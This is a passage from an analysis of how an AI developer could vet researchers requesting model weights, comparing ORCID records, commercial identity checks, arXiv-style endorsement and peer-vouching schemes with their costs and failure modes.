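PhysioNet, an archive of medical data run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has used ORCID to help vet people who request sensitive clinical data. Its staff typically reviewed about 350 applications a week, close to the 375 a week that Meta received for OPT-175B. Applicants complete a course on research ethics and explain why they want the data, and staff often ask for a reference. Applicants can also sign in to ORCID to connect their record. PhysioNet's *Trust Markers with ORCID* (2022) tells them that reviewers look for entries added by publishers and employers.

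ORCID (2022) reports that connecting the two systems took about two months and made it much quicker for staff to verify applicants, but it gives no figures for the time saved or for false applications caught. About 190 users a month connected a record, compared with roughly 1,500 applications. Even if every connection came from a new applicant, only about one in eight applicants used the faster route, so a developer should expect to review most records by hand unless it makes sign-in compulsory.

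Two months of a programmer's time at $50 an hour would cost about $17,000. At Meta's rate of requests, that is about 90 cents per request over a year, plus ORCID's membership fee. Software could then accept a record automatically if it was at least a year old, listed a current job confirmed by the employer, and included two papers with ticks from recognized publishers. Few requesters would meet the employment condition, so the developer might accept a university login instead.

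Suppose a fifth of 375 weekly requests passed automatically. Reading the other 300 records and opening a couple of papers for each might take ten minutes per request, or 50 hours a week. If 40 requesters also needed a call, and each call took half an hour including scheduling, the total would be 70 hours, a little under two full-time jobs. The calls would need staff who understood the research. The average cost would be about $9 per requester. These figures are guesses.

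### Students and newcomers

A first-year doctoral student may have no publications and an empty ORCID record. ORCID advises publishers to treat an empty summary as a reason to look for other evidence, not as a sign of fraud. However, *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* notes that most paper-mill submissions come from authors who are new to the journal or have never published. A fraud filter based on that pattern would also flag honest beginners.

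When a student applies, the publications of the supervisor who confirms the project can show that the laboratory does work that needs the weights. Reviewers need other evidence for people who change fields. A protein chemist who starts to study language models may have 20 excellent papers that don't show a need for the weights. A two-page research plan and a conversation with someone who knows the methods would be more informative, and code from a pilot experiment on an open model would help show that the chemist can carry out the plan.

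## How reliable are commercial identity checks?

A publication record may show that Marta Hallström, the hypothetical postdoctoral researcher, needs a model's weights, but it doesn't show that the person filling in the form is Hallström. Identity proofing tries to confirm this, usually by comparing the applicant with a government document. Many companies buy the service from specialist suppliers. The applicant needs a document and a camera, and the check typically takes less than five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

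### From photograph to decision

Hallström would start by photographing her passport with her phone. The software would prompt her to retake the picture if it was blurred, cropped or obscured by glare. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or scans, and neither does OpenAI (*API Organization Verification*), presumably because editing a picture is much easier than altering a physical document.

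The software then tests whether the passport is authentic. It compares the layout and typefaces with those of a genuine example, looks for signs of editing, and checks that the printed details agree with one another. For instance, the lines of characters at the foot of the photo page include digits calculated from the passport number and date of birth, and a careless forger can get these digits wrong. Many passports also have a chip that holds the same details and photograph, digitally signed by the issuing country. A phone app that reads the chip can detect any change to the data, but software that has only a photograph of the page cannot run this test.

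Next, Hallström takes a selfie. Software converts her face and the passport photograph into two sets of numbers and scores their similarity. The supplier decides what score counts as a match. Requiring a higher score stops more impostors but also rejects more honest people.

A liveness test checks that the selfie came from a person in front of the camera, not from a printed photograph, a mask or a video on another screen. An active test asks the person to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive test only analyses the images.

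Many suppliers also search for the applicant's name and date of birth on watchlists, such as government sanctions lists. This stops only people whom a government has already listed and who apply under a listed name. It can also falsely match people with common names. If the service includes manual review, staff then check unclear cases.

### What the NIST levels require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard, SP 800-63-4, that organizations can use to describe how thorough an identity check is. The volume on identity proofing, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), defines three identity assurance levels (IALs) and grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. A student card with a photograph can be fair evidence, and a driving licence is usually strong. Superior evidence carries the issuer's digital signature, as a passport chip does. The table summarizes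 the rules in NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*.

| Level | Setting | Evidence | Linking the evidence to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Remote or in person | One item, which can be fair | A code sent to an address or phone tied to the evidence is enough; face comparison is optional |
| IAL2 | Remote or in person | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | For a remote check, the provider must link every item, for example by comparing faces, posting a code to a confirmed address, or having the applicant log in to a related account |
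| IAL3 | In person, or at the provider's kiosk with a live agent on video | Same as IAL2 | A face or other biometric comparison with the strongest item; the provider also keeps a biometric sample |

At every level, the provider must confirm the applicant's details against an authoritative or credible source, though at the two higher levels it can use a digital signature instead. It must also notify the applicant at a confirmed address that the check took place. Developers could copy this notification rule at almost no cost, and a letter or email to an independently confirmed address may alert someone whose identity an impostor has just used.

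A passport counts as superior evidence only if the provider verifies its digital signature. If the provider only photographs the page, the passport is strong evidence at best, and IAL2 requires a second item. AI companies ask for roughly one photographed document and a selfie, which therefore do not reach IAL2 by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse mobile driving licences, although a digital credential with a verifiable signature can be harder to forge than a plastic card.

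### How the products performed in government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the parts of a remote identity check separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each kind of error, and published the results under aliases.

Document checks performed worst. DHS tested seven systems on identity documents from Maryland and California and on fraudulent documents supplied with help from a government laboratory. Five accepted more forgeries than the minimum standard allowed, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents (0.6%) accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries. Only one system met the minimum standards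 for both kinds of error.

Face comparison was much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. Ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals, but three rejected more than half of genuine pairs. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that in the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document. Only seven of the 16 systems kept these errors to an acceptable level. An adversary who can choose among many stolen passports will choose one whose owner looks like them, so a developer should ask for the false match rate for demographically similar people, not for random strangers.

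Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active and 12 passive liveness detection systems. Three of the active systems but only one of the passive ones met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. That passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system accepted no attacks but refused about 6% of genuine users.

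These tests show that good products exist and that a developer could easily buy a bad one. Because DHS reported results under aliases, a developer has to ask a supplier whether it took part and which results were its own. The document results may be a poor guide to how well products check passports, since the test used documents from only two US states.

#### Honest applicants who fail

Each part of an identity check can refuse an honest person, so the DHS figures do not show how many would fail a complete check. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) measured this for five commercial products in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. The US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people, who photographed their identity cards and faces at home on their own phones. Four products wrongly refused between 10.5% and 15.8% of them, and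 the fifth refused 53.1%.

One product refused 15.8% of people overall but more than 21.3% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin tones. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. Another product refused 14.6% overall but less than 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. The other three showed no statistically clear differences by race, skin tone, age or gender. However, only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones, and two more products and the one that refused over half of everyone came close to the study's limit for that group.

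Not every test finds differences between groups. The *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs found no significant difference between groups, including Māori and non-Māori users, and the matching step rejected just 0.7%. But the test had only 148 volunteers, so it could easily have missed a modest difference, and it did not cover a complete document check.

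Fatima and colleagues did not tell participants whether they had passed, so nobody knew to try again. Anthropic says most failures can be fixed with better lighting or another document. But the study also left out people who gave up partway, who may have found the technology harder to use. At Meta's early rate of 375 requests a week, the best of the five products would refuse about 39 honest people a week on their first attempt.

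Letting people try again also helps forgers. If a document test accepts 13.8% of forgeries and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five different forgeries has a 52% chance of getting one accepted. The attempts would probably not be fully independent, since software tends to catch the same flaw each time. Even so, a developer should have a person review any applicant who fails two or three times.

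### Four ways past the check

| Method | Document test | Face comparison | Liveness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document with the adversary's own photograph | Has to fail | Works in the adversary's favour | Works in the adversary's favour |
| Stolen document whose owner looks similar | Works in the adversary's favour | Has to fail | Works in the adversary's favour |
| Stolen document and false video of its owner | Works in the adversary's favour | Works in the adversary's favour | Has to fail |
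| Real person who lends their identity | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |

A forger who puts their own photograph on a false document faces only the document test, which performed worst in the DHS results. Checking the printed details with an official source catches an invented person, but it catches a forger who uses a real person's name and number only if the source can also supply that person's photograph.

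AI has made it easier to produce a convincing picture of a document that does not exist. Requiring the physical card helps only if the picture comes from the applicant's camera. In an injection attack, software on the adversary's device feeds prepared images or video into the check in place of the camera's output. The DHS liveness results cover fakes held up to a camera, so a product that did well there may still be vulnerable to injection. NIST requires separate protection against injection. A supplier's own phone app can usually offer more protection than a web page, because the app can inspect the device and its camera.

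Adversaries can also buy the material they need. In 2024, Biometric Update reported on a 404 Media investigation which found that fraudsters sometimes paid people for photographs and videos of their faces, then resold them for use in attacks. Buyers could combine these with a false document from an online service. An identity check would then be run on images of a real person's face.

### North Korean workers with American names

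Document and liveness tests are not designed to stop a real person who agrees to take the check for somebody else. US prosecutions of North Korean IT workers show how well an organized adversary can use other people's identities. The workers pose as Americans to get remote jobs, and their salaries help fund North Korea's missile programme, according to Axios' *The Justice Department indicts two Americans in North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025).

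From about 2021 to October 2024, North Korean IT workers and their helpers in one scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, according to an indictment published by US prosecutors in June 2025 and cited in Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms*. The scheme earned more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In April 2026, two Americans received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months for helping to run it (The Washington Times, 2026).

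Each employer sent a laptop to an address in the United States, where a helper kept it running. The worker controlled it from abroad, so the employer saw an American connection. In the case Axios describes, prosecutors accused two other Americans of hosting laptops in New York and North Carolina and installing remote-access software on them. They also alleged that the defendants created false documents, such as a passport tied to a real US citizen.

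Some people who supplied identities knew how the identities would be used. The Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted for Carrying Out Multi-Year Fraudulent Information Technology* refers to "false, stolen, and borrowed identities". The indicted group earned $88 million over six years, and superiors told some members to bring in at least $10,000 a month, according to ITPro's *US charges 14 members of North Korean IT worker scam*. In a separate case in Georgia, three Americans pleaded guilty to providing US identities to North Korean workers, CyberScoop reported.

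The same identity can be used successfully many times. NE Herald's *North Korea’s high-tech crime ring busted* reports that cases leading to five guilty pleas in November 2025 involved more than 136 companies and the identities of at least 18 Americans. That suggests an average of seven or eight companies per identity, though there may have been more than 18 victims. Exclusion lists shared between AI developers could reduce this reuse.

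The comparison with weight requests has limits. The charges do not establish how many employers used a document and liveness check, so the failure rate of such checks cannot be calculated from them. They do show that a state-backed group can find dozens of willing helpers, real names and domestic addresses. The main aim was money, but the Justice Department says North Korean workers have also stolen sensitive data from their employers and used it for extortion.

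Someone who lends their identity could complete the whole check themselves and then hand over the weights. If the developer allowed downloads only from certain countries, a helper in one of them could host a laptop for the download. The developer has a better chance of catching the lender by asking for evidence about the research. Someone who rents out their name for a few hundred dollars probably has no university post and would struggle to explain an interpretability experiment on a call. A real scientist who lends their name would be much harder to catch.

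### How AI companies use identity checks

OpenAI began verifying organizations in April 2025, and those that passed could use more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). At first, one identity document could verify one organization every 90 days. By October 2026, each person could verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI warned that trying to verify more might lead to blocked access.

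OpenAI now asks for identity verification, business verification or both before people can use certain products, models or programmes. For a business, it may check official registration or tax records and ask for evidence that the applicant is authorised to apply. Applicants who fail keep their existing access, and those who pass may still need separate approval. Biometric Update reports that for Daybreak, OpenAI's computer-security scheme, its supplier Persona checks applicants' documents and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

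Anthropic also uses Persona and may ask people to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. From 8 July 2026, its privacy policy allowed it to request a document scan, a selfie and a template of the person's face. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said this applied to a small group of users with flagged accounts, who could use the check to appeal instead of being suspended outright.

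Neither company publishes how many genuine users fail its checks or how many false identities it catches, so their use of the checks is not evidence that the checks work well.

### The danger of keeping passports

A programme that collects thousands of passports becomes a target for thieves. In October 2025, the social platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained photographs of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have over two million photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. A support contractor had been using the documents to review appeals about users' ages. Manual review is fairer to people whom software wrongly refuses, but it gives more staff and contractors access to their passports.

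Specialist suppliers can make serious mistakes too. Bîzgă (2026), in *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records*, describes a database of about a billion records from 26 countries that researchers found open to anyone on the internet in November 2025. It appeared to belong to the identity-checking company IDMerit, which disputes the report, according to Biometric Update. Governments have similar problems. A 2026 breach at the French agency that issues identity documents affected 11.7 million people, according to Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data*.

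Schneier (2026), in *One Million Passports Leaked Online*, points to a leak of almost a million passports collected by an age-check system for cannabis shops. The system had put a valuable document at risk for a trivial purchase. The same criticism would apply to a developer that demanded passports for a model much like one already free to download. Other adversaries can also use leaked images to make forgeries or to look for a passport owner who resembles them.

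The simplest protection is to delete the images quickly. Fatima and colleagues required suppliers to delete all data within 24 hours of each check. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord allowed storage for up to seven days in a short trial of Persona. A developer could keep only the verified name, the type and country of the document, the date, the result and the supplier's reference number. It might keep the images of refused applicants a little longer so that those applicants can appeal. Quick deletion is harder at NIST's highest level, because the provider has to keep a biometric sample.

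Anthropic leaves the identity document and selfie with Persona and looks at them there when necessary, for example during an appeal. This avoids a second copy, but applicants still have to trust both companies. If several AI developers use the same supplier, one breach there could expose people who applied to any of them.

#### Applicants without an accepted document

Some honest researchers have no document that the software will accept. OpenAI requires an unexpired document from a supported country or territory, while Anthropic accepts documents from most countries. Neither accepts a temporary paper document. A refugee with an expired passport, or a scientist waiting for a renewal, could fail the check. Others may have a valid passport but refuse to send it to a foreign company, especially if they fear their own government.

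NIST recommends that providers offer more than one way to verify identity. At IAL2, a trained person can compare the applicant with their identity document over video, or the provider can post a code to an address it has confirmed with an official source. NIST considers the posted code a reasonable defence against large-scale fraud, but relatives can intercept it and criminals can redirect mail. A developer could also let a university's personnel office check the document in person and confirm the result from an official account. The researcher would then show their passport only to their employer, which has probably seen it already.

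Another advantage of a live video call over an automatic check is that NIST requires the staff who run it to learn the signs of coercion and manipulation. They might notice somebody whispering answers off camera, though a genuine researcher being coerced could easily hide the pressure for ten minutes.

### What the check costs

An automatic check of a document and selfie might cost a developer $1 to $3, but this is a planning assumption, since prices vary with volume, the country of the document and any extra searches. The share of applicants who need human review is also uncertain. The products in the study by Fatima and colleagues, apart from the worst, refused roughly 10% to 16% of honest people on a single attempt. If retries solved some of these cases and watchlist searches added a few, 5% to 15% of applicants might need human review.

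If each review takes 15 minutes at $50 an hour, the average cost would be about $1.60 to $5 per applicant, including the supplier's fee. With 375 requests a week, reviewers would spend 5 to 14 hours a week on reviews. An IAL3 check would cost far more, because applicants have to travel and the provider needs staff and secure premises or kiosks. It might be realistic for 50 recipients of a very dangerous model, but hardly for 5,000 around the world.

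### What a verified name is good for

A verified name is most useful after something goes wrong. If a marked copy of the weights appears online, the developer can trace it to a person, not just an email account, and then take legal action or give the name to the police. This works even against someone who lends their identity, since their name is on record. CyberScoop reports that a woman who assisted the North Korean scheme was sentenced to 102 months in prison. The threat of legal action is weaker if the recipient lives in a country whose courts will not act.

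An identity check provides almost no evidence of why someone wants the weights, and genuine researchers who leak them or come under pressure to do so will pass using their real identities. A developer should therefore not let passing the check make up for a missing affiliation or a weak reason for needing the weights.

For a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, the developer should read the passport chip where possible, use products that have done well in independent tests, and speak to each recipient on video. For less dangerous models, a university login with multi-factor authentication may identify an employed researcher well enough without the developer collecting another copy of their passport.

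## Can researchers vouch for one another?

A passport check can confirm Marta Hallström's name, and her university can confirm her job, but her former colleagues know whether she wrote the code behind her papers and whether she tends to leave confidential files on shared drives. Peer vouching uses this knowledge by having a programme admit a newcomer when people it already trusts say they know them. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has the most experience with vouching in science, and in 2026 it began to rely on it much more heavily.

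### What an arXiv endorsement means

arXiv requires an endorsement before somebody submits their first paper in a subject area. The newcomer sends a six-character code to an established author, who enters it on arXiv's website. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the area, and arXiv counts only papers submitted between three months and five years ago. It asks endorsers to know the newcomer or look at the paper, and not to endorse anyone who is unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. They do not have to check that the work is correct. They can also register a refusal, which arXiv's administrators see and other users do not.

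For years arXiv automatically endorsed people from known institutions, so most academics never had to ask anyone for an endorsement. An institutional address was an easy-to-check sign that someone belonged to a research community, and volunteer moderators could catch many unsuitable papers at a glance. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, described this filter to Singh (2025) as "career review", as opposed to peer review.

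Language models weakened both parts of the filter. Moderators could no longer recognize an empty paper by its clumsy prose. When Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicize a new theory of the universe, he got a complete paper and advice to register with an institutional email address. Singh suggests that a co-author or colleague should vouch for every first-time author instead.

arXiv tightened its rules for mathematics in December 2025. According to *Math Endorsement*, an author can now get automatic endorsement only with both an institutional address and a claim to an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. Everyone else needs a personal endorsement. On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an institutional address alone from first-time authors in any field, Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Ralph Wijers, who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, blamed a rising tide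 of fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. He said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

Submissions to arXiv have kept growing, from about 26,000 in September 2025 to 40,363 in September 2026 (Singh and Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). But these totals are a poor test of endorsement because they do not separate newcomers from established authors. In 2025, Ginsparg attributed the surge mainly to new submitters. A year later, Boboris emphasized the growing number of papers per author, which endorsement does not limit. The new rule may have kept out many newcomers while established authors used AI to write faster.

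An arXiv endorsement is evidence that someone belongs to a research community, not that they are safe. An endorser who followed the instructions would approve a competent virologist who was planning an attack. arXiv can correct its mistakes more easily than a developer releasing weights, since its moderators can reject an endorsed author's paper and its administrators can revoke the endorsement.

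#### When endorsers do not know the newcomer

arXiv advises newcomers to approach someone they know, such as a thesis supervisor. If they know nobody suitable, it suggests finding the authors of related papers and writing to them. Endorsers then have to judge strangers. Monperrus, a software researcher who receives many such requests, publishes a three-step procedure. He asks for a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity and a complete draft of the paper, and then runs the draft through an automated AI review.

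This is a sensible way to decide whether a paper belongs on arXiv, but it would give a developer almost nothing new about a weight request, because the developer can check a profile and run an AI review itself. Vouching is worthwhile only when the voucher knows something the developer could not easily find out. The developer should therefore ask how long the voucher has known the requester, whether they have met in person, what they worked on together, and whether the voucher has seen the requester handle confidential data. The last question matters most, because very few other checks provide any evidence about conduct.

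### How one bad vouch can admit many people

If approved researchers can vouch for others, an impostor who gets approved can vouch for more impostors. Creating many false identities to gain influence or access is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that a central authority can stop them completely only by ensuring that each person gets only one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check. A developer is a central authority and could make those checks, but they would take much of the labour that vouching was supposed to save.

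Computer scientists have looked for an easier defence in the pattern of who knows whom. They draw the network as a graph, with a dot for each identity and a line between any two that trust each other. *SybilFrame* (2015) divides the graph into a region of honest users and a region of false identities. Lines that join the two regions are attack edges. An adversary can freely add any number of dots and lines to the false region, but each attack edge requires an honest person to accept a false identity. Suppose an adversary invents ten researchers who all vouch for one another and persuades only Hallström to vouch for one of them. The ten have 45 lines among themselves, but only one attack edge connects them to the honest region.

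#### Random routes

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) used this bottleneck to limit how many false identities an honest user would accept. Each user randomly pairs their incoming lines with their outgoing ones and keeps the pairing fixed, so a route that arrives from one friend always leaves towards the same other friend. An existing user accepts a newcomer if enough of the newcomer's routes cross their own. In a well-connected network of *n* honest users, routes of about √*n* · log *n* steps are very likely to cross.

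Routes from a false identity must cross an attack edge to reach the honest region. Since the pairings are fixed, all routes that enter through the same attack edge follow the same path from there. Each user along the path records which identity's route reached them after each number of steps, and can record only one identity per number. An adversary can therefore get no more false identities accepted through one attack edge than there are steps in a route, however many they invent.

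In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues presented a successor of the same name, which replaces the long routes with many short ones. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) explains that each user runs about √*n* routes of about log *n* steps and registers their identity on the last line of each route. Two users' routes match if they end on the same line. An attack edge now lets in only about log *n* false identities. The table compares the two bounds using base-2 logarithms. It ignores constant factors, which could make the true numbers several times larger.

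| Honest users | False identities per attack edge, SybilGuard | False identities per attack edge, SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 315 | About 10 |
| 10,000 | About 1,330 | About 13 |
| 1,000,000 | About 20,000 | About 20 |

#### Where the assumptions fail

Both bounds require that there be few attack edges. SybilLimit's guarantee holds only while their number stays well below *n*/log *n*, which is about 750 for 10,000 users. The bounds also require the honest network to be "fast mixing", meaning that someone who followed random lines from any starting point would, after a few steps, be about equally likely to be on any line. If honest users form separate cliques, routes from one clique rarely reach another, and the software wrongly treats honest outsiders as false identities.

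Real networks often break these assumptions. In 2010 Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured several social networks and found that many mixed much more slowly than the designers of these defences had assumed. Networks based on real acquaintance, such as scientific co-authorship, were among the slower ones. This is a problem for weight requests, because a vouching network of scientists would look a lot like a co-authorship network. A small field in one country might have almost no links to the laboratories where the programme started.

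The assumption about attack edges has not held up well either. In 2011 a team led by Zhi Yang studied false accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most had connected to real users and not to each other. People on social networks accept friend requests from strangers freely, so this finding may overstate the problem for a scheme in which vouchers sign a statement. In *SoK*, a 2013 review of these defences, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues argue for the more modest aim of identifying a trustworthy neighbourhood around a given honest user. A developer could apply this by starting with researchers it knows and trusting vouches less the further they are from that group, but this would give the first group a lasting advantage.

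#### A vouching network in use

Ğ1, a digital currency that pays every member a basic income, relies on vouching to stop people from joining twice to collect extra income. A newcomer needs certifications from five members, each of whom can certify at most 100 people. The newcomer must also be within five steps of at least 80% of the network's well-connected members.

Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculated how many false members five colluding members could create in this network. In theory, they could create about 20 billion, but only if every well-connected member had certified all five. Using the real network as of April 2020, which had 2,590 members, Isenmann then simulated a simple attack by each of 100,000 random groups of five. A typical group could create about 100 false members, and a few could create about 1,500, though a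 cleverer attack might create more.

The simulation leaves out the five-day wait that Ğ1 requires between certifications. With the wait, each of the five colluders would need about 500 days to certify 100 people, which would give honest members more than a year to notice. That delay is useful for a currency because each false member takes only a little money each month.

### One false member is enough

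In systems that count votes or share out money, the harm from a Sybil attack grows with the number of false identities, and thirteen false members among 10,000 cannot outvote the rest. But one false member is enough to steal model weights, since any others would download the same file. Bounds on the number of false identities are more relevant to hosted access, where an adversary might spread suspicious queries across many accounts so that none attracts attention.

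A developer releasing weights should therefore worry less about the shape of the vouching network than about how hard it is for an adversary to get a first genuine researcher to vouch for them. Suppose, using invented figures, that one researcher in 20 would vouch for a plausible stranger who asked politely. An adversary who wrote to 100 researchers would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one who would vouch for them. Requiring two vouches would barely help, because the chance of getting two is still about 96%.

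A simple change to the procedure would help much more. If the requester must name two vouchers at the start and the developer contacts them, the adversary's chance falls to one in 400. The developer would have to record refusals, as arXiv does, and limit how often a requester can name replacements. Honest requesters sometimes name someone who is on leave or never answers email, so a missing reply should not count as a refusal.

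The developer should also independently find the email address of each person who vouches and have that person log in through their institution. Otherwise, an adversary can supply an address they control, as fraudsters have done when suggesting peer reviewers. Similarly, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that outsiders had added whole research collaborations to arXiv papers without telling them.

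### Trust that an adversary earns

A patient adversary can earn trust through useful work instead of deceiving strangers by email. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression tool found on most Linux computers. Its only maintainer was Lasse Collin, a volunteer who worked on it in his spare time. During 2022, several accounts with little other history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to hand over some control. Jia Tan, who had been helpful and reliable, became a co-maintainer.

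In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor. Anyone with a particular secret key could use it to run commands on affected computers through OpenSSH, a program for logging in remotely. The software developer Andres Freund noticed that logins had become slightly slower, investigated, and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March, before most Linux systems had installed the new version.

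Collin had more than two years of evidence that Jia Tan was competent and helpful, more than most vouchers could offer. The evidence was accurate, but it came from online work under a name that was probably fake. The complaining accounts, which were probably fake too, added pressure to trust Jia Tan quickly. Requiring an identity check or a voucher who had met Jia Tan in person would have made the operation harder, although a state could have sent a real person.

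An adversary seeking weights would need less patience than Jia Tan, who had to keep Collin's trust until the backdoor had spread. Someone who has downloaded the weights can disappear the next day. Freund was able to find the backdoor because Jia Tan had to publish the altered software, but a thief can use a copy of a model in private. But few adversaries will spend two years seeking one model when better ones may have overtaken it by then. The danger is greater if a single approval gives access to every restricted model that a developer releases.

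#### Vouching for programmers

Since XZ Utils, open-source projects have gained a more routine reason to care about who contributes, because anyone can now use AI to generate plausible but useless code in bulk. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool to deal with this. A project keeps a plain text file of people it has vouched for, and can automatically turn away code from anyone else. Maintainers can also block people by denouncing them. A project can use other projects' lists as well as its own.

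The tool is cheap, easy to inspect, and good at its main job of keeping out people who make no effort. But Jia Tan, who put the backdoor in XZ Utils, would have got onto the list within months. Shared lists also spread errors, since one project may vouch for someone who fixed a spelling mistake and another may treat that vouch as evidence of good character. Developers that shared vouches for weight requests would need to record what each voucher actually confirmed and for which model.

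### Rules for vouchers

#### Two unrelated vouchers

Two people who vouch for a researcher provide independent evidence only if the same lie, loyalty or bribe is unlikely to sway both. Hallström's supervisor and another member of the same laboratory have probably heard the same account of her project from the same person. A developer could require that the people vouching come from different institutions and have not published together in the past three years. Software could check most of this from publication records.

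The requirement is hard on people in small fields, where almost everyone has published with everyone else, and on beginners who have worked in only one laboratory. A reviewer could make an exception if the second voucher knew the requester in another way, for example as a thesis examiner. Unrelated vouchers also tend to know the requester less well, so it may be best to ask one close colleague about conduct and one more distant expert about whether the research needs the weights.

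#### Quotas

Limiting how many people each researcher can vouch for reduces the harm that one careless or dishonest voucher can do. It also gives vouchers a reason to turn down strangers, because they have few vouches to give. Ğ1's limit of 100 is too high, and five a year would be closer to the number of students and colleagues whom a senior researcher knows well enough to vouch for.

arXiv's recent experience suggests how people will get round a quota. On 1 October 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month. The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, predicted that large collaborations would simply take turns. arXiv then received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge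 the policy, and without the limit the total might have been higher still. A developer should expect vouchers in the same laboratory to take turns as well, and could set a second limit for each laboratory.

#### Penalties

arXiv's penalties for authors are a reasonable starting point for vouchers. According to CERN Courier, an author whose paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risks suspension for a year. In some cases arXiv then accepts only work that has passed peer review, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. It holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they agreed to be listed, and when one member of a large collaboration breaks the rules it does not suspend thousands of colleagues.

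Carelessness is harder to prove in a voucher than in an author who cites an invented reference, because the reference is in the paper, while a leak by a requester does not show that the voucher was careless. Automatic exclusion after one leak would be as unfair to people who vouch often as to large universities. If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, someone who vouches for five people a year has about a 5% chance of at least one leak in ten years. Under such a rule, many people would refuse to vouch for anyone they had not known for years.

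A fairer rule would depend on whether the voucher told the truth. Someone who falsely claimed to have worked with the requester could lose both the right to vouch and their own access to future models, while an honest voucher would at most have to answer questions. The developer could also pause a voucher's other pending recommendations while it investigated, which would delay honest requesters by a few weeks but may stop a second theft by the same group.

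#### Expiry

A colleague's opinion from 2023 is weak evidence about somebody in 2026, who may have new debts, a new employer or a new grievance. arXiv similarly ignores endorsers' papers that are more than five years old. A developer could let each vouch lapse after a year and ask for a new one before the requester downloads another model. Expiry mainly protects against old accounts that someone else has taken over and people whose circumstances have changed. It would not have exposed Jia Tan, whose record was getting better each year.

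### What vouching would cost

Volunteers do much of arXiv's vetting. The service spent about $6.7 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Physics Today (2026). At around 24,000 submissions a month, that is about $23 per paper for everything, including software and nearly 30 staff. Even so, Boboris reports that September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

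If each voucher for a weight request spent 20 minutes answering the developer's questions, two vouchers would give up about $33 worth of time per request, at the wage of about $49 an hour that NIH assumes for investigators. At Meta's early rate of 375 requests a week, vouchers would spend 250 hours a week, equivalent to more than six full-time jobs, and the developer would presumably not pay for any of it.

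The developer's own costs would be much lower. If software contacted the vouchers and checked their logins, staff might spend five minutes reading the answers. If one request in five also raised a question that took ten minutes to resolve, the average would be seven minutes per request, or about $6 at $50 an hour. Staff would spend about 44 hours a week in total, just over one full-time job.

Finding enough researchers to vouch could be harder than paying staff. At the same rate, two vouches per request would mean 39,000 vouches a year. If each researcher could vouch for at most five requests a year, the programme would need 7,800 active researchers, and it would start with none. It would have to invite established researchers who had not requested the weights themselves, perhaps choosing them, as arXiv does, by their number of recent papers in the field. Requiring vouches also puts newcomers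 without contacts at a disadvantage, a complaint that *Open Letter* (2026) makes about arXiv.

Waiting for two people takes longer than waiting for one. If 70% of vouchers replied within a week, independently, only 49% of requests would have both replies by then. If 70% of the remaining vouchers replied the following week, the figure would rise to 83%. The other requesters would need reminders or replacement vouchers, so some honest people would probably wait a month.

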